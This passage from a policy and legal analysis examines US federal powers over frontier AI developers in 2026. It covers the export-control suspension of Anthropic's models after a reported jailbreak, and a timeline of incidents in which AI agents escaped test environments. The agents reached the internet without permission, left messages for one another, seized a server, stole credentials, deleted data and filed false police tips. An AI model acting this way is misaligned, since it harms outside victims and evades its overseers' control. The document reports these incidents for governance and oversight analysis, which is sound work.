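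CISA would then get its report from the victim, who may know only that somebody broke in. The developer has the agent's logs and knows which instructions it received, how it escaped and whether other copies did the same. CISA's subpoena power does not clearly extend to that information, because the power exists to make covered organisations report their own incidents.

The Act exempts security testing that a system's owner has requested in good faith. A developer could not rely on that exemption for an attack on someone who had not agreed to testing. But losing the exemption would not give the developer a duty to report, because the incident would still be the victim's.

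### Congress

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony on any subject on which Congress could pass a law, which plainly includes regulating AI companies. A committee doesn't need to suspect a crime or show that the attack meets a definition of a cyber incident. It could ask the developer in the example for the agent's logs, internal emails and earlier test results, and question the developer's chief executive under oath.

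In September 2026, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Such an inquiry usually starts with a letter, which a company can legally ignore, although few do. OpenAI would be legally required to answer only if a committee or subcommittee with subpoena power issued a subpoena.

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena with a deadline of days, but enforcing it may take months. Refusing to comply is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply. The larger obstacle is often political, since the majority party usually controls subpoenas. Senators who wanted to investigate a developer that the White House favoured would need colleagues willing to vote with them.

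Congress is also poorly placed to monitor developers continuously. Its committees can hold an inquiry to establish what happened in one serious case, but they have few technical staff and move on to other subjects.

### Federal contracts

The government can require information from its suppliers by contract, without a new statute. A contract could require a developer to report any escape within a day and to hand over test results for each new model. These duties could extend to attacks on companies that have nothing to do with the government. A supplier that broke the terms could lose the contract, and one that lied to get paid could face heavy damages under the False Claims Act.

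Existing contract terms are narrower. A standard Pentagon clause requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects their systems that hold certain defence information or their ability to provide critical support to the military. A developer whose agent attacked an unrelated company would not have to report the attack under this clause unless it also affected those systems or that support.

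A national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, takes a different approach to contracts. Just Security quotes its instruction that no company should be able to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which American forces depend. Contract clauses that carry this out would require developers to tell the government about important changes to a model. But they are meant to stop a supplier from disabling a model in wartime, and would not necessarily cover a dangerous ability that the developer discovered and left unchanged.

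Contracts also bind only companies that want government business and are allowed to have it. The Pentagon gave up much of its ability to impose reporting duties on Anthropic through contracts when it designated the company a supply chain risk and refused to contract with it.

### What the government may publish

An agency that obtains the facts may still be unable to share them, because several of these laws limit what the government can publish.

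| Route | Can the government publish what it learns? |
|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Not if the company asks for confidentiality or the president considers the information confidential, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. |
| Federal Trade Commission | It can publish findings in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential business information. It can use evidence in a case. |
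| Securities filings | The company's Form 8-K and final prospectus are public. A confidential draft prospectus is not public until the company files it openly before the sale. |
| Critical-infrastructure law | CISA can publish anonymous findings drawn from many reports. The reports themselves are exempt from release under FOIA. |
| Congress | Yes, if the committee chooses to. |
| Federal contracts | It depends on the contract and on FOIA's protection for confidential business information. |

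The Defense Production Act has the strictest confidentiality clause. An official who wilfully publishes protected information faces up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to provide it. BIS said in its 2024 proposal that it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential. If the scheme had gone ahead, the government would have learned far more about frontier models, perhaps without the public learning anything new.

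Under the clause, the president may still release information after finding that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Withholding information about a model that can hack hospitals or power stations could meet that test, but the test might not cover a model that defrauded pensioners, however many people it harmed. The clause restricts only the government, so a developer can publish its own answers. It can also tell BIS that it does not want confidential treatment.

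Some secrecy is justified because companies are likely to report sooner and more fully if they do not expect competitors or hackers to read their reports. The critical-infrastructure law also encourages candour by generally barring regulators from using a report to punish the company that made it, and by protecting the company from lawsuits over the act of reporting. But a hospital deciding whether to install an agent needs to know which model attacked somebody, and anonymous findings about trends do not identify the model.

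Congress can get around some of these limits. The FTC cannot use the FTC Act's confidentiality rules to withhold information from congressional committees, although it must tell the company when a committee requests its information. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits for what they say and publish as part of their legislative work. A committee could therefore ask the FTC for a developer's account of an attack and read it into the record at a public hearing.

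## Which federal powers could restrict or stop a model?

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to license AI models or take a dangerous one off the market. But the government has stopped a model once, in June 2026, when it used export control law against Anthropic. In other cases it could try statutes on economic emergencies, military supply, consumer protection or hacking. Most of these laws would barely affect a model that American staff use inside a developer's offices.

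### How a control on exports became a shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he required the company to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

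Americans lost access to the models because of the rule on deemed exports, although the order did not forbid them to use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Showing controlled technology to a French engineer on a work visa in California is legally an export to France.

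To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship or immigration status. An email address does not show that, and an IP address shows at most where the user is. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Business customers made the problem harder because many of them connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), so Anthropic sees a request from a company rather than a person. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a customer's foreign employees could be using the model this way. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everybody, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

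The shutdown affected people with no apparent link to the government's concern. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, lost a model its platform depended on, and its developers in Canada were foreign persons under the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the two models when it lost access.

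The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If it lasted, it could also make it very hard for American developers to hire from abroad. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, although the two share an underlying model. American employees could lawfully have used both throughout.

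### The reported way round the safeguards

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order. The fullest account of the government's thinking came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. As Rozenshtein relates it, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control as a last resort when it refused.

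Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company concluded that the technique had bypassed a safeguard without unlocking the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

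Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

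Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while trying to get its product back, so they need outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who said he had seen the research, provided some. Gold reports that he found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that could justify such a reaction. Officials may still have feared that somebody could extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. The comparisons do not rule that out, because they covered only what the Amazon researchers had already got the model to do.

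In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could still have found a serious gap in them, but outsiders cannot tell without its results.

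### How access returned

The government lifted the controls in two stages. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

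Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Lutnick attached conditions, and according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. One developer therefore accepted a duty, which Congress had never enacted, to report to the federal government or risk another shutdown.

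The department did not publish the June letters. Bloomberg obtained and published the first, and reporters saw the others. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and the results of any tests on rival models. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Other developers would need the same information to avoid similar treatment.

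### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

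Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation is about particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, including the British government's testers. The statute's section on emerging technologies has no list of countries, but according to the House members, it requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology to control. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review took place and that a letter to one company did not need one. His answer may be enough under the regulation, but it does not clearly address the members' point about the statute.

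A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. The model's weights are the clearest candidate for controlled technology, but they stayed on the company's servers. A customer abroad sent a question and received an answer. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mondaq notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export control, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

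The first of the government's two possible replies concerns distillation, in which somebody sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy abilities this way, giving the laboratory access to the model may amount to giving it the technology. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because the regulations exclude ordinary software's object code, the form a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

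The second reply is that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests this could apply to information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as cyberattack tools. This argument could support an order to stop giving foreign users hacking help, but it is much weaker support for preventing a Canadian from using Fable 5 to draft a contract.

Even if a court accepted the government's reading, export control would not stop a developer's American staff from using a dangerous model in the United States, or the developer from training a more powerful one. It could also do little about an open model, because the regulations generally exempt published software.

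### Orders by private letter, and the limits on court review

BIS calls a notice like the one Anthropic received an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments first.

The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government keeps them private and often follows them with public restrictions. Secrecy makes sense when a letter names a suspicious buyer who might otherwise find another supplier, but it achieves much less when a product with hundreds of millions of users suddenly becomes unavailable.

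The Export Control Reform Act also makes such a letter harder to challenge in court, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions people normally use to sue over arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statutory power, but the Supreme Court warned in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. Anthropic might therefore have lost even if its lawyers had the better reading of the word "export".

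Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) says that the company accused the government of exceeding the Act and claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working with it. A developer negotiating to get its main product back has good reason not to antagonise the officials who control it.

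### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury already uses this power to stop American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it suits restricting remote access to a model better than export law does. The government could use it to cut off access for named hackers, companies or whole countries.

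The Berman Amendment, which has no equivalent in export law, prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. A chatbot's written answer looks like informational material, although the government could argue that working attack code is a tool. The existing emergency over foreign threats to American information technology may also be an unsuitable basis for restricting a model, according to Harvard Law Review, because it was designed for imports. The president could declare a new emergency, but judges might still read IEEPA narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in Learning Resources v. Trump (2026) when it held that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

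IEEPA is poorly suited to restricting internal deployment because there is no obvious foreign transaction to block when a developer's American employees run its model on American servers. Government lawyers might cite a foreign investor's stake in the company, but a court would probably want a closer connection between that stake and the use of the model.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

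Besides its survey power, the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill certain defence orders before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. These powers exist to obtain things for the government. When the Pentagon threatened in February to use the Act against Anthropic, it wanted more access to Claude.

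A priority order could still delay a developer's internal work on a model, which export controls cannot stop. If the military needed computing capacity, the government could put its order ahead of the developer's training run in the same data centre. But the developer could resume training once the government had what it needed, or move the work to another data centre.

A judge would probably be suspicious if the government demanded capacity it had no plan to use. The Act also limits the president's power to control how goods are distributed in the civilian market, generally requiring a finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. In the best-known precedent, Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), President Truman had seized steel mills to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without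 authority from Congress. An order to close a data centre would raise the same problem unless a statute allowed it.

### Consumer protection

Besides deception, the FTC can act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. After a hearing, the commission can order a company to stop the practice, and it can ask a federal court for an injunction in the meantime.

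The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies delete or stop using AI systems. In 2021 a settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC said its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both cases ended in settlements, so they do not establish what a court would impose on a developer that contested the case.

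The FTC may also have more influence over internal deployment than the Commerce Department does. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for poor data security that exposed customers to hackers. The commission could argue by analogy that a developer acts unfairly if it runs agents in a badly secured test environment and they break out and steal people's data. The commission would have to show actual or likely injury to consumers, which is difficult if a model has only done something alarming in a test.

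Any order would also have to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to make a model "safe" could fail for the same reason. The commission would need to name particular measures, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet, and might need CAISI's help to choose them.

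### Prosecution for hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the most natural law to apply after a computer break-in, but it is poorly suited to preventing one. The Act punishes unauthorised access, so a developer that runs a dangerous model on its own computers commits no offence under it until the model gets into someone else's computer.

The clearest case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be against a person who used a jailbroken model to attack a hospital. Prosecuting a developer over its agent's escape is harder because the government must prove intent. The Supreme Court also read part of the Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021), and courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favour.

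A prosecution could deter other developers, and a conviction could lead to forfeiture of property used in the crime. But the case might take years, and the model could stay in use during that time. A victim with sufficient losses might get faster results by suing, because the Act also lets judges issue injunctions in civil suits. The victim would still have to prove that the developer had broken the law.

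### Constitutional objections to licensing models

Requiring a licence for a model could restrict speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people use the model to produce, but not the weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export licensing of his encryption software. The courts that sided with him treated source code as speech because people can read it, whereas weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. The case left no binding precedent.

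Even if a model has some First Amendment protection, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system with proper safeguards. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and gave no reasons, so it would compare badly with that standard if a court decided that it restricted speech. The government would reply that it was controlling what the model could do to computers, not what it could say. It could also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, although in that case Congress had passed a specific statute.

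Anthropic could have made a second First Amendment argument, that the order punished it for its views. The company had already made that claim about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, as OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) describes, and Judge Lin accepted it in August. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. But retaliation would be harder to prove here than in the Pentagon case, because Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act and they lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

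The major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress, is a greater threat to any permanent licensing system. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Deciding who may use a general-purpose technology is a major question, and the Export Control Reform Act does not mention AI models. The government's best argument is that courts have traditionally given the president more freedom in national security. That argument weakened in February, when three of the justices who rejected the IEEPA tariffs relied on the doctrine even though the case concerned foreign trade.

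Lack of process is the objection that best fits what happened in June. A presidential order forced Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence before the shutdown. However, courts have long said that nobody has a guaranteed right to trade abroad, which would help the government defend a true export control. Mark and Scher think due process claims against a well-designed licensing law would be weak, but they advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

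### The case for discretion

Defenders of the June order argue that officials sometimes have to act before they can prove their case. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents a quick, broad suspension as the cautious choice if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities. The government can restore access to a model after settling the technical argument, but it cannot take back attack code that somebody has already copied. Some of the evidence may also come from intelligence sources that officials cannot reveal.

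This is a good argument for a short emergency power, but it depends on a mistaken suspension doing little harm. Dozens of security researchers and executives signed an open letter objecting that the order took one of the best tools away from people defending computer systems. President Trump then said in an interview, while the controls were still in force, that he no longer considered Anthropic a threat: "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

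Kessler defended the government's flexibility at the July hearing and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. That may well persuade companies to join the voluntary review, but they still have to guess what would prompt the next letter.

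Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block those that posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, took the episode as a reason for Congress to pass a law on AI.

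## When AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, who told whom?

In most 2026 cases where a model broke into or misused someone else's system, the victim did not notice, so only the developer could report the incident, and it usually did so weeks or months later. The main exception was Hugging Face, which detected the attack on its systems itself and told law enforcement and the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

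### The cases and their dates

"Unknown" in this table means that the accounts cited here give no date. The developer or the victim may well have one.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Government told | Public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model, fourth break-in | January | August | By September | Unknown | September, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | Unknown | 30 July, from Anthropic |
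| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, from Google after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | About 10 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government) | By September; first source unknown |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July (it had already detected the attack) | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
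| Anthropic model, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (the victim was a city) | 9 October, from the police |
| OpenAI agents, US government sites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, from OpenAI |
| Meta model | August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic model, State Department visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October (the victim); 9 October (SI Force) | By 9 October, from *The New York Times* and the department |

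Most of these dates come from the developers. OpenAI gave its chronology in a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for the three organisations. Victims supplied a few others. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported an intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Philadelphia police gave the dates for the false tip, including the day Anthropic said it found out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

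The cases differ greatly in seriousness. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers behind its dataset service, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One Anthropic model got into a company's database, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The Philadelphia and State Department cases involved false or unwanted submissions through public web forms, with no break-in. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI's agents also interacted with the SEC and Census Bureau websites in ways the company had not intended, but this does not necessarily mean they got past any security.

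Accounts disagree about the year in which most of the visa forms were filed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official who listed 19 applications in August and one in May, without giving a year. MeriTalk, citing *The New York Times*, places all 20 between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but its date would explain why the official listed August before May. If that date is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice those forms.

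The hacking took place in May, and Google confirmed it in September. Fischer and Presta wrote that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, probably counting from the day the company found out, which would have been in July or early August.

### Late detection and late reporting

A victim may learn of an incident late because the developer has not noticed it, or has noticed it but said nothing. The next table shows these two delays separately, in days. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

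| Case | From event to developer's knowledge | From knowledge to telling the victim | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | 182–242 | Unknown | 213–272 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three organisations | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Google's Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | 93–152 |
| Medicare portal | About 53 | About 31 | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | 9 | Same day | 10, for OpenAI's role |
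| Philadelphia police | 72 | 9 | 83 |
| Visa forms of August, if in 2026 | 21–60 | 8–17 | 39–69 |

Anthropic reported its incidents fairly quickly once it found them, but it was slow to find them. It identified the three break-ins on a Friday, when at least one was already about three months old, and contacted the organisations three days later, on Monday.

In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before the Australian government heard of it, 84 days after the agent got into the portal. A rule requiring notice to victims within 72 hours of discovery would have cut those 84 days to about 56. The rule would also have helped in the Gemini case, if Google did know for nearly two months, but notifying victims would not by itself have informed the public.

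A law meant to speed up discovery would have to make developers monitor tests while they run or search the records soon afterwards. Anthropic said that until late July neither it nor the contractor that built the tests knew the machines had internet access, and that real-time monitoring would have helped to reveal it sooner. Cutting off internet access is simpler. After the October disclosures, Anthropic did so in all of Claude's internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

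A deadline that starts at discovery can also reward a company for not looking, because a developer that never searched its records would have less to report and would look safer. Anthropic found the three break-ins by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth break-in only while collecting material for METR, the outside research group it had asked to investigate. According to its later assessment, Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The visa forms and the police tip turned up when it began looking for milder cases.

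Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted its own search, which began two days later, on 23 July. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and a government office that kept the report confidential, Anthropic might have kept running tests on machines connected to the internet. This is a good reason to tell the public about an incident even when the victim already knows.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack

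OpenAI was the fastest of the developers to tell the public, counting from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack. But its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI took the server offline and told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the next day. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

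Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. So the failure at this stage was mostly in judgement and in passing information up the company. Better alarms or a deadline for notifying victims would not necessarily have fixed that.

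It also shows how much depends on how a law defines "discovery". A regulator that started the clock on 26 May would count 56 days to OpenAI's public statement. OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody knew in May of any harm to an outsider. Its investigators later found that agents had used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials that month, but the company has no evidence linking that work to the July attack.

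Contact with the victim, Hugging Face, helped OpenAI work out what had happened, because each company had part of the evidence. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, about credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

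The public waited longer for a full explanation. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their own analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the week in which OpenAI found out and decided whom to tell.

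In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. The August report still identifies one of them only as "Organization 1".

### Anthropic's first account and its second

Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the break-ins, and later had to correct it. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real companies for part of an exercise.

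In September Anthropic withdrew much of that. After further experiments, it concluded that its models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the targets were real. It was most worried about Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software. It said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated reasoning. Anthropic had written in July that a model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data, and in September it disclosed that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

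According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, the company also wrote to Congress blaming the misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relates his account.

Anthropic says it rushed the early analysis to disclose quickly. That was probably the right choice, because a company with an intruder in its database needs to know immediately and can wait for an explanation of the model's behaviour. But the early notice would have misled anyone who treated it as final.

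### Who was in a position to tell

The developers ran the models and held the most complete records, so they had the main responsibility for giving notice. In several cases, though, someone else also had some of the evidence or an earlier chance to act.

Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, supplied the test environments in the first three Anthropic break-ins, and Anthropic says the same partner built the tests in the fourth. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It said both could have checked transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". There is no sign that Irregular knew of the break-ins and kept quiet. Anthropic says Irregular learned of them on 27 July, the same day as the victims.

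An outside laboratory was also running the test in which Gemini hacked three companies. This arrangement can divide the evidence, because the contractor may see unusual traffic leaving its network while the developer can read what the model was trying to do. A contractor that notices a break-in first may also hesitate to tell the victim, because the developer is its customer and their contract may require confidentiality. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, but these apply only to the partners' work for Anthropic.

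Breach laws that put the duty to report on the victim would have produced no reports in most of these cases until the developer spoke. Hugging Face, a technology company, had a security team that detected and stopped the agents, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. In Philadelphia, a spam filter stopped the false tip before investigators saw it, which limited the harm but also meant that nobody at the department had reason to ask who had sent it. The State Department left the visa forms unprocessed because they were incomplete.

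Hugging Face had complained to American law enforcement by 16 July, but it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. In October, the agencies that received notice spoke publicly soon afterwards. The Philadelphia police published a statement two days after hearing from Anthropic, and the State Department confirmed the visa forms within about a day. Anthropic's report, published late on 9 October, named neither agency. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that, according to the company, some affected parties had asked it to withhold names. Without the police, the department and the press, the public would have learned only that models had misused some government websites.

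On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute publicly reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A government that tests dangerous models may therefore have incidents of its own to disclose.

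### "Not optional"

Anthropic told the State Department about the October cases on 8 October and contacted the SI Force the next day. The task force responded that same day with a statement to the whole industry. Its leaders said, "This notification and remediation process is not optional," and called it "a critical national security obligation".

They wanted companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair any damage and prevent further incidents. They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public. This demand was broader than those in most reporting laws, which often keep reports confidential.

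But the statement mentioned only one instrument, a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which was apparently the voluntary White House Accord. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The statement also did not define an incident or specify whether "immediately" is counted from the event or from its discovery. Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police nine days after discovery, and the task force did not say whether that was late. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable".

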